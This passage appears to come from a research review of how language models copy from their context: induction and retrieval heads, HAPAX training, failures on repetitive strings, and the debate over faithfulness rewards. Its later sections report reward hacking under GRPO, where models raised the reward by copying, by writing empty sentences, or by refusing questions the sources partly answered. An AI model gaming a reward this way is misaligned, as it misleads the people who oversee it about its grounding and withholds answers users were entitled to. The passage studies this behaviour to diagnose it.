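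An induction circuit uses two kinds of head to continue a phrase that has appeared before. Suppose the prompt contains the policy sentence "Sale items receive store credit" and the model's reply so far is "You will get store". Following the description by Şahin and colleagues, the circuit would work like this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head passes information from each token to the next one. The position of "credit" in the policy now holds a record that "store" came just before it.
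2. In a later layer, an induction head at the end of the reply compares the current token, "store", with these records. The record at "credit" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The head raises the probability of the token it attends to, which makes "credit" more likely as the next word.

None of these steps depends on what the words mean, so the circuit can also continue a string of nonsense. No step checks whether the policy sentence applies to the customer.

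To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of *s* tokens, followed by the same sequence without its last token. At each repeated token, they measure how much attention a head pays to the token that followed the first occurrence. The average is the head's prefix-matching score:

prefix-matching score = (*A*(*s*+1, 2) + *A*(*s*+2, 3) + … + *A*(2*s*−1, *s*)) / (*s* − 1)

Here *A*(*x*, *y*) is the attention weight from position *x* to position *y*. In the sequence "K T B M K T B", *s* is 4. An induction head should attend from the second K to the first T, from the second T to the first B, and from the second B to M. If those three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

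A high score shows where a head attends, but not that it copies. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring heads in a model they had trained in the ordinary way and found that two lowered the probability of the right token.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy an answer from a long text. They ran about 600 needle-in-a-haystack tests on each model. They counted a head as copying a token when the model was writing a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight fell on that same token in the needle.

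retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling them retrieval heads, and roughly half or more scored zero. Corresponding heads in models built from the same base model had very similar scores, so retrieval heads evidently form during the original training and remain after fine-tuning.

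Wu and colleagues then masked heads, that is, blocked their contribution. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's needle score below 50. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When some retrieval heads were masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. When all of them were masked, its answer was the Golden Gate Bridge.

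The heads also matter outside needle tests. Masking them lowered Mistral-7B's F1 on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On MMLU, GSM8K and a set of multi-step questions, masking these heads lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step but hardly affected its direct answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come from knowledge stored in the model's weights. For GSM8K, the reason is probably simpler: a model of this size solves few of the problems without writing out the steps, so masking can't lower its accuracy much.

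The result for step-by-step reasoning shows that copying heads aren't shortcuts in themselves. A model working through an arithmetic problem has to copy the problem's numbers into its reasoning trace, and it seems to use retrieval heads to do so.

The retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying, so it may miss heads that find a passage the model then paraphrases, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. The paper also cites evidence that heads chosen by this score don't carry over well from one subject area to another.

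### Copying words and copying meanings

Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found concept-level heads, which copy a whole word or name as a unit. Llama-2-7B, for example, reads "windowpane" as "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, its token-level heads attend to "window", the next token. Its concept-level heads attend to "ane", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

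To identify the two kinds of head, the researchers ran the model on a repeated sequence, then ran it again with the first copy replaced by random tokens and one head's output transferred from the first run. They counted a head as token-level if its output made the next token more likely. To find concept-level heads, they measured the effect on the *second* token of the next word, because a head that makes that token more likely before the model has written the first must carry information about more than one token.

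They then ablated each kind, which means switching it off, by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary text. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Token-level heads off | Concept-level heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | mostly unaffected | accuracy falls |

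Two other models behaved similarly, although the effect of switching off token-level heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The models could still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them.

With 32 token-level heads turned off, the models paraphrased text they should have copied. Llama-2-7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact form of the same operation.

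A model can therefore copy the content of a passage without its wording, which an overlap rate would mostly miss. But Feucht and colleagues had to damage the models to get these paraphrases, so their experiment doesn't show how often intact models paraphrase the context.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed one such head in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

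The researchers measured how much of the head's behavior this explains by removing everything it did except lowering the probability of words that the model was already predicting and that appeared in the context. This remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. This is unusually thorough evidence for a single head, but GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards. McDougall and colleagues also don't know why models form such heads, or what determines how strongly they act in a given context.

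Suppression also complicates ablation experiments, because switching off a copying head can make it seem less important than it is. In one standard test, a sentence mentions John and Mary and stops just before naming the person Mary gave something to. The model should continue with "John". Three heads do most of the copying of "John" into the output. When the researchers switched them off, later heads partly made up for the loss. Two suppression heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they normally suppress the name that the other heads have copied, and now there was little to suppress.

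### From a copying head to a wrong answer

Showing that a head copies is much easier than showing that it caused a wrong answer in a full task. Suppose a model wrongly answers "full refund" to the question about the sale item, and a retrieval head attends to those words in the policy as the model writes them. The head may only be copying an answer that other parts of the model have already selected. Masking the head might stop the model from writing "full refund", but it might also stop the model from writing "store credit" when that is the right answer.

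Wu and colleagues also saw some errors of this kind without masking. The retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model copied irrelevant content. This shows how the wrong words reached the output, but not why the heads attended to them.

Switching off or redirecting the head on questions the model gets wrong would provide stronger evidence if the model then answered them correctly and still got the other questions right. Ali and colleagues' neuron pruning came close to this on simple tasks. But in the made-up-word task, penalising the heads that favoured the copied word didn't lead the model to write the correct one. None of the head studies described here has run such a test on a realistic policy or reading question.

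### Why training produces copying

A language model learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text, which repeats many words and phrases. A novel uses the same names throughout, and a Java program may contain "public static void" dozens of times. A circuit that continues repeated phrases will therefore often predict the next token correctly.

To find out how much depends on this, Şahin and colleagues devised a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally adjusts a model according to how well it predicts every token, but HAPAX ignores the prediction of any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. In "the red box is open and the red box is full", it ignores the predictions of the second "red", "box" and "is", though the model still reads these tokens.

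In 41.7 billion tokens of training text, 31.7% of the tokens met this condition. An induction circuit could supply the right token in all of these cases, but a model doesn't always need one. Some are common pairs such as "of the", which a model can often predict from grammar alone.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same text, one normally and one with HAPAX. These are some of the results:

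| Test | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens (a quarter of the way through training) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Picking the first of five listed words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| SQuAD questions | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with no example sharing the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In a control run, the researchers ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random. That model repeated random tokens 93.5% of the time, almost as often as the normal one. The HAPAX model therefore copied less because of which tokens it ignored, not how many. The control covered only the first quarter of training. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on random tokens was 66% below the normal model's, a smaller gap than before, which suggests that some copying ability came back.

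Fewer heads also developed strong prefix matching in the HAPAX model. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, all suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Language Models “Grok” to Copy* that, in ordinary training, copying ability lags at first and then rises abruptly.

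Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to remove copying more directly. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model still copied by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting the weights of any head that became too good at matching, but a small model ended up with three times as many such heads as usual. A model seems to find some way to copy repeated text as long as training rewards predicting it.

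Ordinary training also makes models better at copying what follows an item than what precedes it. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, gave Llama and Qwen models a list of characters and asked for the one just after, or just before, a given character. Every model did better on the character after, which is the one an induction circuit supplies, even though the two tasks are equally learnable in theory. Fine-tuning on the tasks removed the difference in cases where a model can, in theory, learn to handle longer lists.

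### What the abstractive scores imply

Performance on abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals, barely dropped with the loss of copying. This counts against Olsson and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis that induction circuits underlie a wide range of learning from examples.

Copying can also raise a model's score on tasks that aren't supposed to allow it. In the standard version of these tests, one of the solved examples sometimes has the same answer as the question. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the normal model's average fell from 20.6% to 15.1%, so about a quarter of its score depended on having the answer in the prompt. The effect was largest on tasks with few possible answers. The normal model's score fell from 64.6% to 2.7% on classifying the sentiment of a text, and from 23.9% to zero on matching musicians with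 their instruments, which has only four possible answers.

These drops don't measure copying exactly, because a model that understood the text could still answer wrongly. When the right label is missing from the examples, the model may not know that label is an option, and every example suggests some other label.

The HAPAX model's average rose when the shared answers were absent, and its sentiment score rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. Its training probably made it less likely to repeat anything from the prompt, which would lower its score when the right answer is there and raise it when the answer is absent. If so, neither comparison is neutral, because the standard version favours the normal model and the version without shared answers favours HAPAX.

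A fairer comparison uses the tasks where excluding shared answers made almost no difference. On four language tasks, including plurals and past tenses, the HAPAX model averaged 39.8% and the normal model 30.3%. On eight translation tasks, the averages were 6.1% and 4.3%. These results support the claim that these abilities don't depend on strong copying, although both models scored very low on translation.

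The main comparison used one random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights. Two more seeds, run on different hardware, gave similar patterns, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. In that pair, HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard version and normal training scored 23.0%. Without shared answers, HAPAX scored 30.3% and normal training 18.4%. All of these models are much smaller than current ones, and Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that more complex reasoning tasks may behave differently.

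### Training on examples that are too similar

Developers can also strengthen copying by accident when they fine-tune a model. One popular method trains the model on prompts that contain solved examples, so users can later improve its answers by supplying new ones. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of choosing these examples, using four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the tests were on translation.

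Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from examples afterwards, even from one nearly identical to the sentence to be translated. Models always trained with the most similar examples available did use close matches, but they translated less well when the prompt contained no close matches. They were also more prone to blind copying, which means reusing an example's answer whether or not the example is relevant.

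To measure blind copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the test sentence among the examples and then shuffled the translations so that every example had the wrong one. A model that relies on similarity to the test sentence should give the translation now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may give one of the others. The copy score is the closest word match between the model's output and any of those other translations. It fell during training on random examples and stayed higher during training on similar ones.

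Malu and colleagues treat this as a stress test, because no real prompt would contain shuffled translations. The score can also overstate copying, because one of the "other" translations is the correct one. A model that ignored the examples and translated the sentence by itself would seem to be copying to some extent. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the models trained on similar examples relied least on the knowledge in their weights. Still, the researchers describe the increase in copying as mild.

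Their explanation is that a model can't learn to tell relevant examples from irrelevant ones if every example it sees is relevant. Their remedy is to mix the training prompts, so that some have random examples, some have similar ones, and some have one similar example among random ones. Models trained on this mixture used close matches well and still performed well without them, and their copy scores fell during training.

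### Exact copying of repetitive strings

A model that copies too readily can still fail when the task is to copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. One task was to reproduce strings 128 to 4,095 symbols long, made from only two different symbols. Another was to rewrite a list of 200 to 500 measurements of a repeating wave as a Python list. Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy on the longer ones was often well below 50%.

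One way to copy a string is by position, which means counting the symbols written so far and fetching the next one by its number. Another is by context, which means finding where the last few symbols copied appear in the original and writing whatever came after them, as an induction circuit does. Copying by context works well on varied text but fails when the text repeats.

Suppose the model is copying the string "a b a b b a b a" and has written "a b a b". The last two symbols, "a b", occur three times in the original, followed by "a", then "b", then "a". The correct next symbol is "b", but two of the three matches are followed by "a". Matching all four symbols would identify the correct next symbol here, but in a string that repeats one block for 1,000 symbols, even a very long match may not.

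The drop in accuracy on longer strings is weak evidence for copying by context. A single wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that gets each symbol right 99.9% of the time would reproduce only 37% of 1,000-symbol strings, however it copies them.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence because it kept the length at 1,000. Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipped some symbols at random. All three models in this test copied less accurately when there were fewer flips, and so more repetition. If the difficulty depended only on the amount of information to reproduce, the more regular strings should have been easier to copy. The models may have lost their place among identical blocks, or they may have continued the regular pattern and missed the flips. Either error would suggest that they relied on the surrounding text and not on position.

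Wen and colleagues conclude that models copy both by position and with induction heads. In a small transformer that they trained to copy, some attention went to the markers at the ends of the string, which could help the model track position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by position.

Changing how a model represents position made it copy much more accurately. The researchers gave every token a row number and a column number, starting a new row after each line break, so that each symbol of the copy had the same column number as its original. They trained two language models of 1.4 billion parameters, one with this scheme and one with the standard scheme, and fine-tuned both on copying. On a type of repetitive string that wasn't in the fine-tuning data, the model with row and column numbers had an accuracy of 100%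 at the shortest test length and 87.3% at eight times that length. The standard model's accuracy was 21.6% and 0%.

Veitsman and colleagues found related errors in more natural-looking text. They had models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens in the style of Lorem Ipsum, the mock-Latin filler text. Errors usually began right after a token that had several different continuations in the paragraph. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, so meaningful text seems to give them enough other clues to keep their place.

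### Whether newer models still fail

Wen and colleagues switched off or limited written reasoning for at least three of their five models, which may have lowered the scores. All five are also older than the leading models of December 2026.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) found that frontier models still had the problem. The models copied random strings of lower-case letters almost perfectly, but on long runs of a repeated letter they sometimes wrote far too many letters and sometimes stopped early.

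Guo and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for overruns. They prove that for certain transformers with limited information about position, once a run of one letter is long enough, adding another copy of the letter doesn't change the prediction for the next token. A model of this kind that correctly writes the last "a" of a long run must therefore write another. The proof doesn't cover the position method that most current models use, but in their experiments, small models with that method also failed on long runs of one letter.

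Models make errors when copying useful text as well as strings of 1,000 identical letters. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from medical papers, pieces of code and random security keys. The models made frequent errors, mainly replacing a word in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative or continuing past the end of the requested passage. An overrun in a contract may have a different cause from an overrun in a string of identical letters, because the model must also work out where the requested clause ends.

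In Qwen3-8B, most of these errors occurred when the top two candidate tokens had nearly equal scores. When the model copied correctly, the right token usually scored much higher than any other. Zhang and colleagues therefore built an add-on that proposes a stretch of the source text, checks it token by token and adjusts the scores in close cases. Across three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, it raised the average share of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms, without changing the models' weights.

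## Faithfulness rewards and the dispute over whether copying is grounding

To reduce claims that the sources don't support, some researchers train models to copy more from their sources, while others train them to copy less. Long and colleagues argued in October 2025 that a model that quotes its sources has less opportunity to invent things. A year later, Pham and colleagues argued that rewarding a model for faithfulness encourages it to copy, and that copying isn't grounding. They call a sentence grounded only if it is in the model's own words, adds something to the question, and is supported by the sources.

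### An older problem in summarisation

Researchers studying summaries encountered this problem first. *FEQA* (2020) noted that programs that build summaries from whole source sentences are largely faithful because they copy, and that factual errors become more common as the wording departs from the source. A new method could therefore look more faithful just because it copied more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a control for this. They sorted training examples into four groups by copy coverage and fine-tuned the language model BART on each group, without trying to make it more faithful. Three annotators then judged each of 200 summaries from every model for faithfulness. On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, the model trained on the lowest-coverage group had 50% coverage and 72% faithfulness, compared with 87% and 89% for the model trained on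 the highest-coverage group.

These four models show how much faithfulness to expect from copying alone. In the table, the last column interpolates between them.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Expected at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

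Loss Truncation drops the training examples that a model fits worst, and DAE trains only on words that a checker accepts as factual. Both seemed to improve on ordinary training by three or four points, but neither did better than the control. A gap of about a point means little with 200 summaries, so the two methods are best treated as equal to the control here. DAE did beat the control on a second dataset, from WikiHow.

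The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one summary from each of the four control models and, among those a trained checker accepts, picks the one with the least copying. When human judgments replaced the checker, the chosen summaries had a faithfulness of 98% and a coverage of only 64%. The 98% is inflated because the same judgments were used to choose and score the summaries. Still, the result shows that a faithful summary with fairly little copying was usually available, and that the difficulty was recognising it.

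### The case for copying more

Long and colleagues start from a correlation in *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported and contradictory words. They measured the copy coverage and density of six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more had fewer marked errors. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found at least one marked error in 29.6% of the collection's 5,767 answers to questions.

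The correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only six models. *LUMINA* (2025) lists them as Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They differ in size and training, and a more capable model might both quote more and make fewer mistakes for unrelated reasons.

Pham and colleagues provide better evidence for the same claim, using the human labels on 131,087 sentences from the collection. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the sources, and authored otherwise. The annotators marked errors in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the authored ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the least copied tenth to 0.6% in the most copied tenth.

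Long and colleagues devised three ways of prompting a model to copy:

- In CP-Order, the model extracts the relevant source sentences word for word and puts them in order.
- CP-Link does the same but lets the model add linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one prompt write an answer and another review it, for up to five rounds. It stops early only if a copying score reaches 0.99, which requires a coverage of at least 98%.

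DeepSeek-V3 averaged 71.9% faithfulness on two automatic checkers when instructed to answer strictly from the context. The average was 80.5% with CP-Link, 88.9% with CP-Refine and 91.0% with CP-Order. The comparison did not control for the amount of copying, so these gains have the weakness that Ladhak and colleagues identified.

Long and colleagues also had a language model compare the answers in pairs, looking for distorted facts and false connections. They turned the results into ratings, where higher is better. CP-Order and CP-Refine did well, but CP-Link scored below the ordinary instruction for three of the four models. With Llama-3.1-8B, CP-Link raised faithfulness from 70.7% to 82.0% but lowered the rating from 1,536 to 1,387.

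The linking text is probably the cause. A model could write, "Sale items receive store credit because returned items receive a full refund within 30 days." Both halves are copied from the refund policy, but the "because" is false. Quoting accurate sentences therefore doesn't prevent a model from making unsupported claims about how they relate.

### Training on 365 samples

To train CopyPasteLLM, Long and colleagues took 365 questions with source texts and had DeepSeek-V3 write six answers to each, three with ordinary prompts and three with the copying prompts. They filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, then had a language model rank those that passed. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the best copy-paste response and added wrong answers to the other copy-paste responses, a step they call answer stamping.

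Each question produced about five pairs of responses, one better and one worse. The researchers used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

The main test came from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024). Its counterfactual part uses passages that contradict common knowledge. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that the expected answer follows the passage even when the passage is false. For example, if a passage says the Moon is made of marshmallows, the expected answer is "marshmallows".

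| Base model | CopyPasteLLM | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 80.2% (Context-DPO) |
| Mistral-7B | 89.3% | 77.1% (Context-DPO) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 68.1% (CoCoLex) |

These are large gains from very little data, but the comparison favours CopyPasteLLM. Of its 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the model had still been trained on the same kind of question. Context-DPO had been trained on 18,000 examples from a different benchmark, ConFiQA. The widest gap, for Llama-3.1-8B, is the least informative, because neither alternative tested on that model involved training.

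CopyPasteLLM fell behind Context-DPO on ConFiQA, which also uses false contexts. Its Llama-3-8B version scored 81% to 87% on the benchmark's three parts, compared with 88% to 92% for Context-DPO, which, unlike CopyPasteLLM, had trained on ConFiQA. CopyPasteLLM still beat the best of the other methods that hadn't trained on it by 5 to 9 points, so what it learned does carry over to other questions.

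CopyPasteLLM may have learned something other than copying, though. The accuracy figures come from single-letter replies, which contain no reasoning or quoted text. When the models reasoned in writing on FaithEval, the Llama-3-8B version of CopyPasteLLM included the reference answer in 37.2% of its replies, compared with 36.7% for Context-DPO. Long and colleagues note that FaithEval's reference answers are lengthy and hard to match exactly.

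Removing answer stamping also sharply reduced performance on ConFiQA, often to nearly the level of the untrained model. Removing the copy-paste responses from the training data lowered the results, so they helped too. But a stamped answer directly trains the model to prefer a particular conclusion, and on FaithEval that is always the one in the passage. When both responses in a pair are mostly quotation, the final answer is the main consistent difference between them.

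Long and colleagues' study of the model's internals supports this. They concluded that training had lowered the model's confidence in its memorized knowledge but had hardly changed how it represented the context.

### What following a false passage shows

A false passage is a useful test of where an answer came from. If a model answers "marshmallows", it can't have taken the answer from ordinary knowledge about the Moon. In the refund example, this test would catch a model that gives the usual practice of shops regardless of the policy.

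The test wouldn't detect a model that copies from the sentence sharing the most words with the question, since that model would also answer "marshmallows" without any reasoning. A low score is hard to interpret too. GPT-4o scored 47.5% on these questions and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, perhaps because GPT-4o has more knowledge that contradicts the passage. Whether a model should repeat a false statement without comment depends on what the user wants. Long and colleagues warn that heavy copying can reproduce errors in the source.

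A false passage tests reasoning only if it implies the answer without stating it. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, by Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for this purpose that separates whether a conclusion is logically valid from whether it agrees with known facts.

Two parts of ConFiQA come closer to this than FaithEval does, because they require a model to follow a chain of facts, one or all of which are false. But Long and colleagues offered only three options: the answer that follows from the false context, the true answer and "unknown". If the true answer doesn't appear in the passage, a model could succeed by choosing the option that does.

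Their results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, are more informative about interpretation. Experts agreed easily on some answers and had to negotiate the rest. The table compares CopyPasteLLM with its base model, which was given the ordinary instruction to use only the context.

| Base model and questions | Ordinary instruction | CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, experts agreed | 75.5% | 86.9% |
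| Llama-3-8B, experts negotiated | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, experts agreed | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, experts negotiated | 46.4% | 44.9% |

The training helped when the evidence was clear and made little difference when it was ambiguous. Long and colleagues expected this, since an ambiguous text may contain no passage that settles the question. The result suggests that the model became more likely to rely on what a source plainly states, but no better at inferring what an unclear source implies.

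*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a different test, with two contexts that ideally differ only in whether they include the key information. The model should answer when the information is there and decline when it isn't. A model that always copies the nearest match would fail to decline. CopyPasteLLM might do poorly on this test because, as its creators acknowledge, their method assumes the context is sufficient to answer the question.

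### Why the reward favours copying

Pham and colleagues' argument begins with arithmetic. Their faithfulness reward, *R*, is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model accepts as supported. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which *n*<sub>c</sub> are copied and *n*<sub>a</sub> are authored. If the checker accepts a share *s*<sub>c</sub> of the copied sentences and *s*<sub>a</sub> of the authored ones, then:

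*R* = (*n*<sub>c</sub>*s*<sub>c</sub> + *n*<sub>a</sub>*s*<sub>a</sub>) / *n*

Writing ρ for the copied share, *n*<sub>c</sub>/*n*, gives:

*R* = ρ*s*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − ρ)*s*<sub>a</sub> = *s*<sub>a</sub> + ρ(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>)

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, the reward rises whenever the model copies a sentence instead of writing one. By the human labels, the supported share is *s*<sub>c</sub> = 0.981 for copied sentences and *s*<sub>a</sub> = 0.878 for authored ones. A model that copies four sentences in ten therefore gets a reward *R* of 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103, or 0.919. Copying seven in ten raises *R* to 0.950, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

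The formula shows that a developer can't tell from a rising reward whether the model has become better at writing supported sentences. It doesn't show that the second answer is worse. That answer's share of unsupported sentences fell from 8.1% to 5.0%, which is the benefit that Long and colleagues want.

The checker also accepts sentences that aren't copied more often when they resemble the source. Pham and colleagues sorted these sentences by their similarity to the closest source sentence, and the checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A model can therefore also raise the reward by paraphrasing the source more closely.

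### Training on the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the average of eight answers to the same question. They also tried two penalties, one for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) and one for copying, and used DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the reward.

The table gives results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. A sentence counts as empty if the checker would accept it given only the question. Exact match here means the share of short reference answers that appear somewhere in the reply.

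| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
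| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

With GRPO alone, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers became much less informative. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no sentence that the model had written itself. Exact match fell partly because the answers got shorter, and a 14-word reply has little room for several reference answers.

The last row is good evidence that the reward itself encourages copying. The two answers in each pair contained almost the same amount of copied text, so the pairs did not directly favor copying, but copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

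A model can also exploit the reward without copying. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO alone, copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. The model came to produce sentences such as "A song was released", which earned a reward of 99.8 but an exact match of 0.5. The reward encourages any sentence the checker is unlikely to reject, whether or not it is a quotation.

This also explains why the copy penalty failed. Pham and colleagues set it just high enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. Qwen3.5-9B could then keep a high reward by writing that the passages didn't contain the answer, because this copied nothing and the checker tended to accept it. Most of the empty sentences in that row were probably these refusals. Across all the tests, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered. The penalty had a milder effect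 on the two Llama models, which mostly wrote shorter answers. In the GEAR experiments described earlier, a penalty on copied distractors also failed when used alone.

The rise to 72.8% shouldn't be taken as typical, because it came from training without the KL penalty that developers normally include. With the penalty, average copying across five datasets changed by between −7 and +9 points, depending on the model, but one of the models refused 44% of questions, up from 5%.

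Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also checks for it in models trained to reason faithfully, by measuring how similar each new sentence of a reasoning trace is to the text before it.

### Credit for each sentence

GRPO applies the same adjustment to every word of an answer, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. In the untrained models' answers, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected and nearly the same share of the grounded ones (75.5%).

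Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise its credit depends on the checker's probability *p* that the passages support it. With the threshold of 0.5 that they used:

credit = 1 + log₂ *p*

The credit is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker is certain. ASC then subtracts the average credit across all sentences in the eight answers from each sentence's credit and divides the result by the standard deviation of the credits. Sentences with above-average credit become more likely and those with below-average credit less likely.

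Suppose the answers to the refund question contained only three different sentences, each appearing equally often:

- "Sale items receive store credit." This is copied, so it earns 0.
- "Customers can return items." The question already implies this, so it also earns 0.
- "Because your item was on sale, the shop will give you credit and not your money back." If *p* is 0.9, this earns 0.85.

After the adjustment, the first two sentences score −0.7 and the third scores +1.4. Under the ordinary reward, an answer made up of all three would get full marks. The example also shows a drawback of ASC, which makes the copied sentence less likely even though it is a correct and complete answer.

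Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested them on five datasets, three of which played no part in the training. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The averages before and after training were:

| Model | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% |
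| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% |

Human annotators confirmed the improvement in one setting, finding that 24.8% of authored sentences from Llama-3.1-8B were unsupported after training, down from 33.2% before. Every model refused less often, and exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of its original value.

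The tests for copying and emptiness seem to affect how much the models write more than how reliable each sentence is. A simpler reward, which also scored sentences separately but left out both tests, gave a lower average error rate than ASC for three of the four models, but those models copied more and wrote fewer supported sentences of their own. Pham and colleagues reasonably argue that a low error rate is less impressive when a model has avoided risky sentences. But that leaves ASC's clearest advantage in a quantity it directly rewards.

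The benefit to readers is less certain. On the three datasets with reference answers, the share of key points covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%, so much of the additional authored text probably replaced quotations or added detail that the references lacked. When two language models judged whole answers, neither ASC nor the untrained models clearly did better. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and the rest were ties. That is too few pairs to be sure of a difference.

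ASC also gives a model no incentive to say that the passages lack an answer. Models trained with it answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused, and the judge usually preferred the refusals. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the alternatives had only one training run, so the exact differences between methods may not hold elsewhere.

### Where the two positions conflict

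The two groups agree that copied sentences are rarely unsupported, and the human labels are strong evidence for this. Pham and colleagues also accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward already encourages verbatim quotation where an application needs it.

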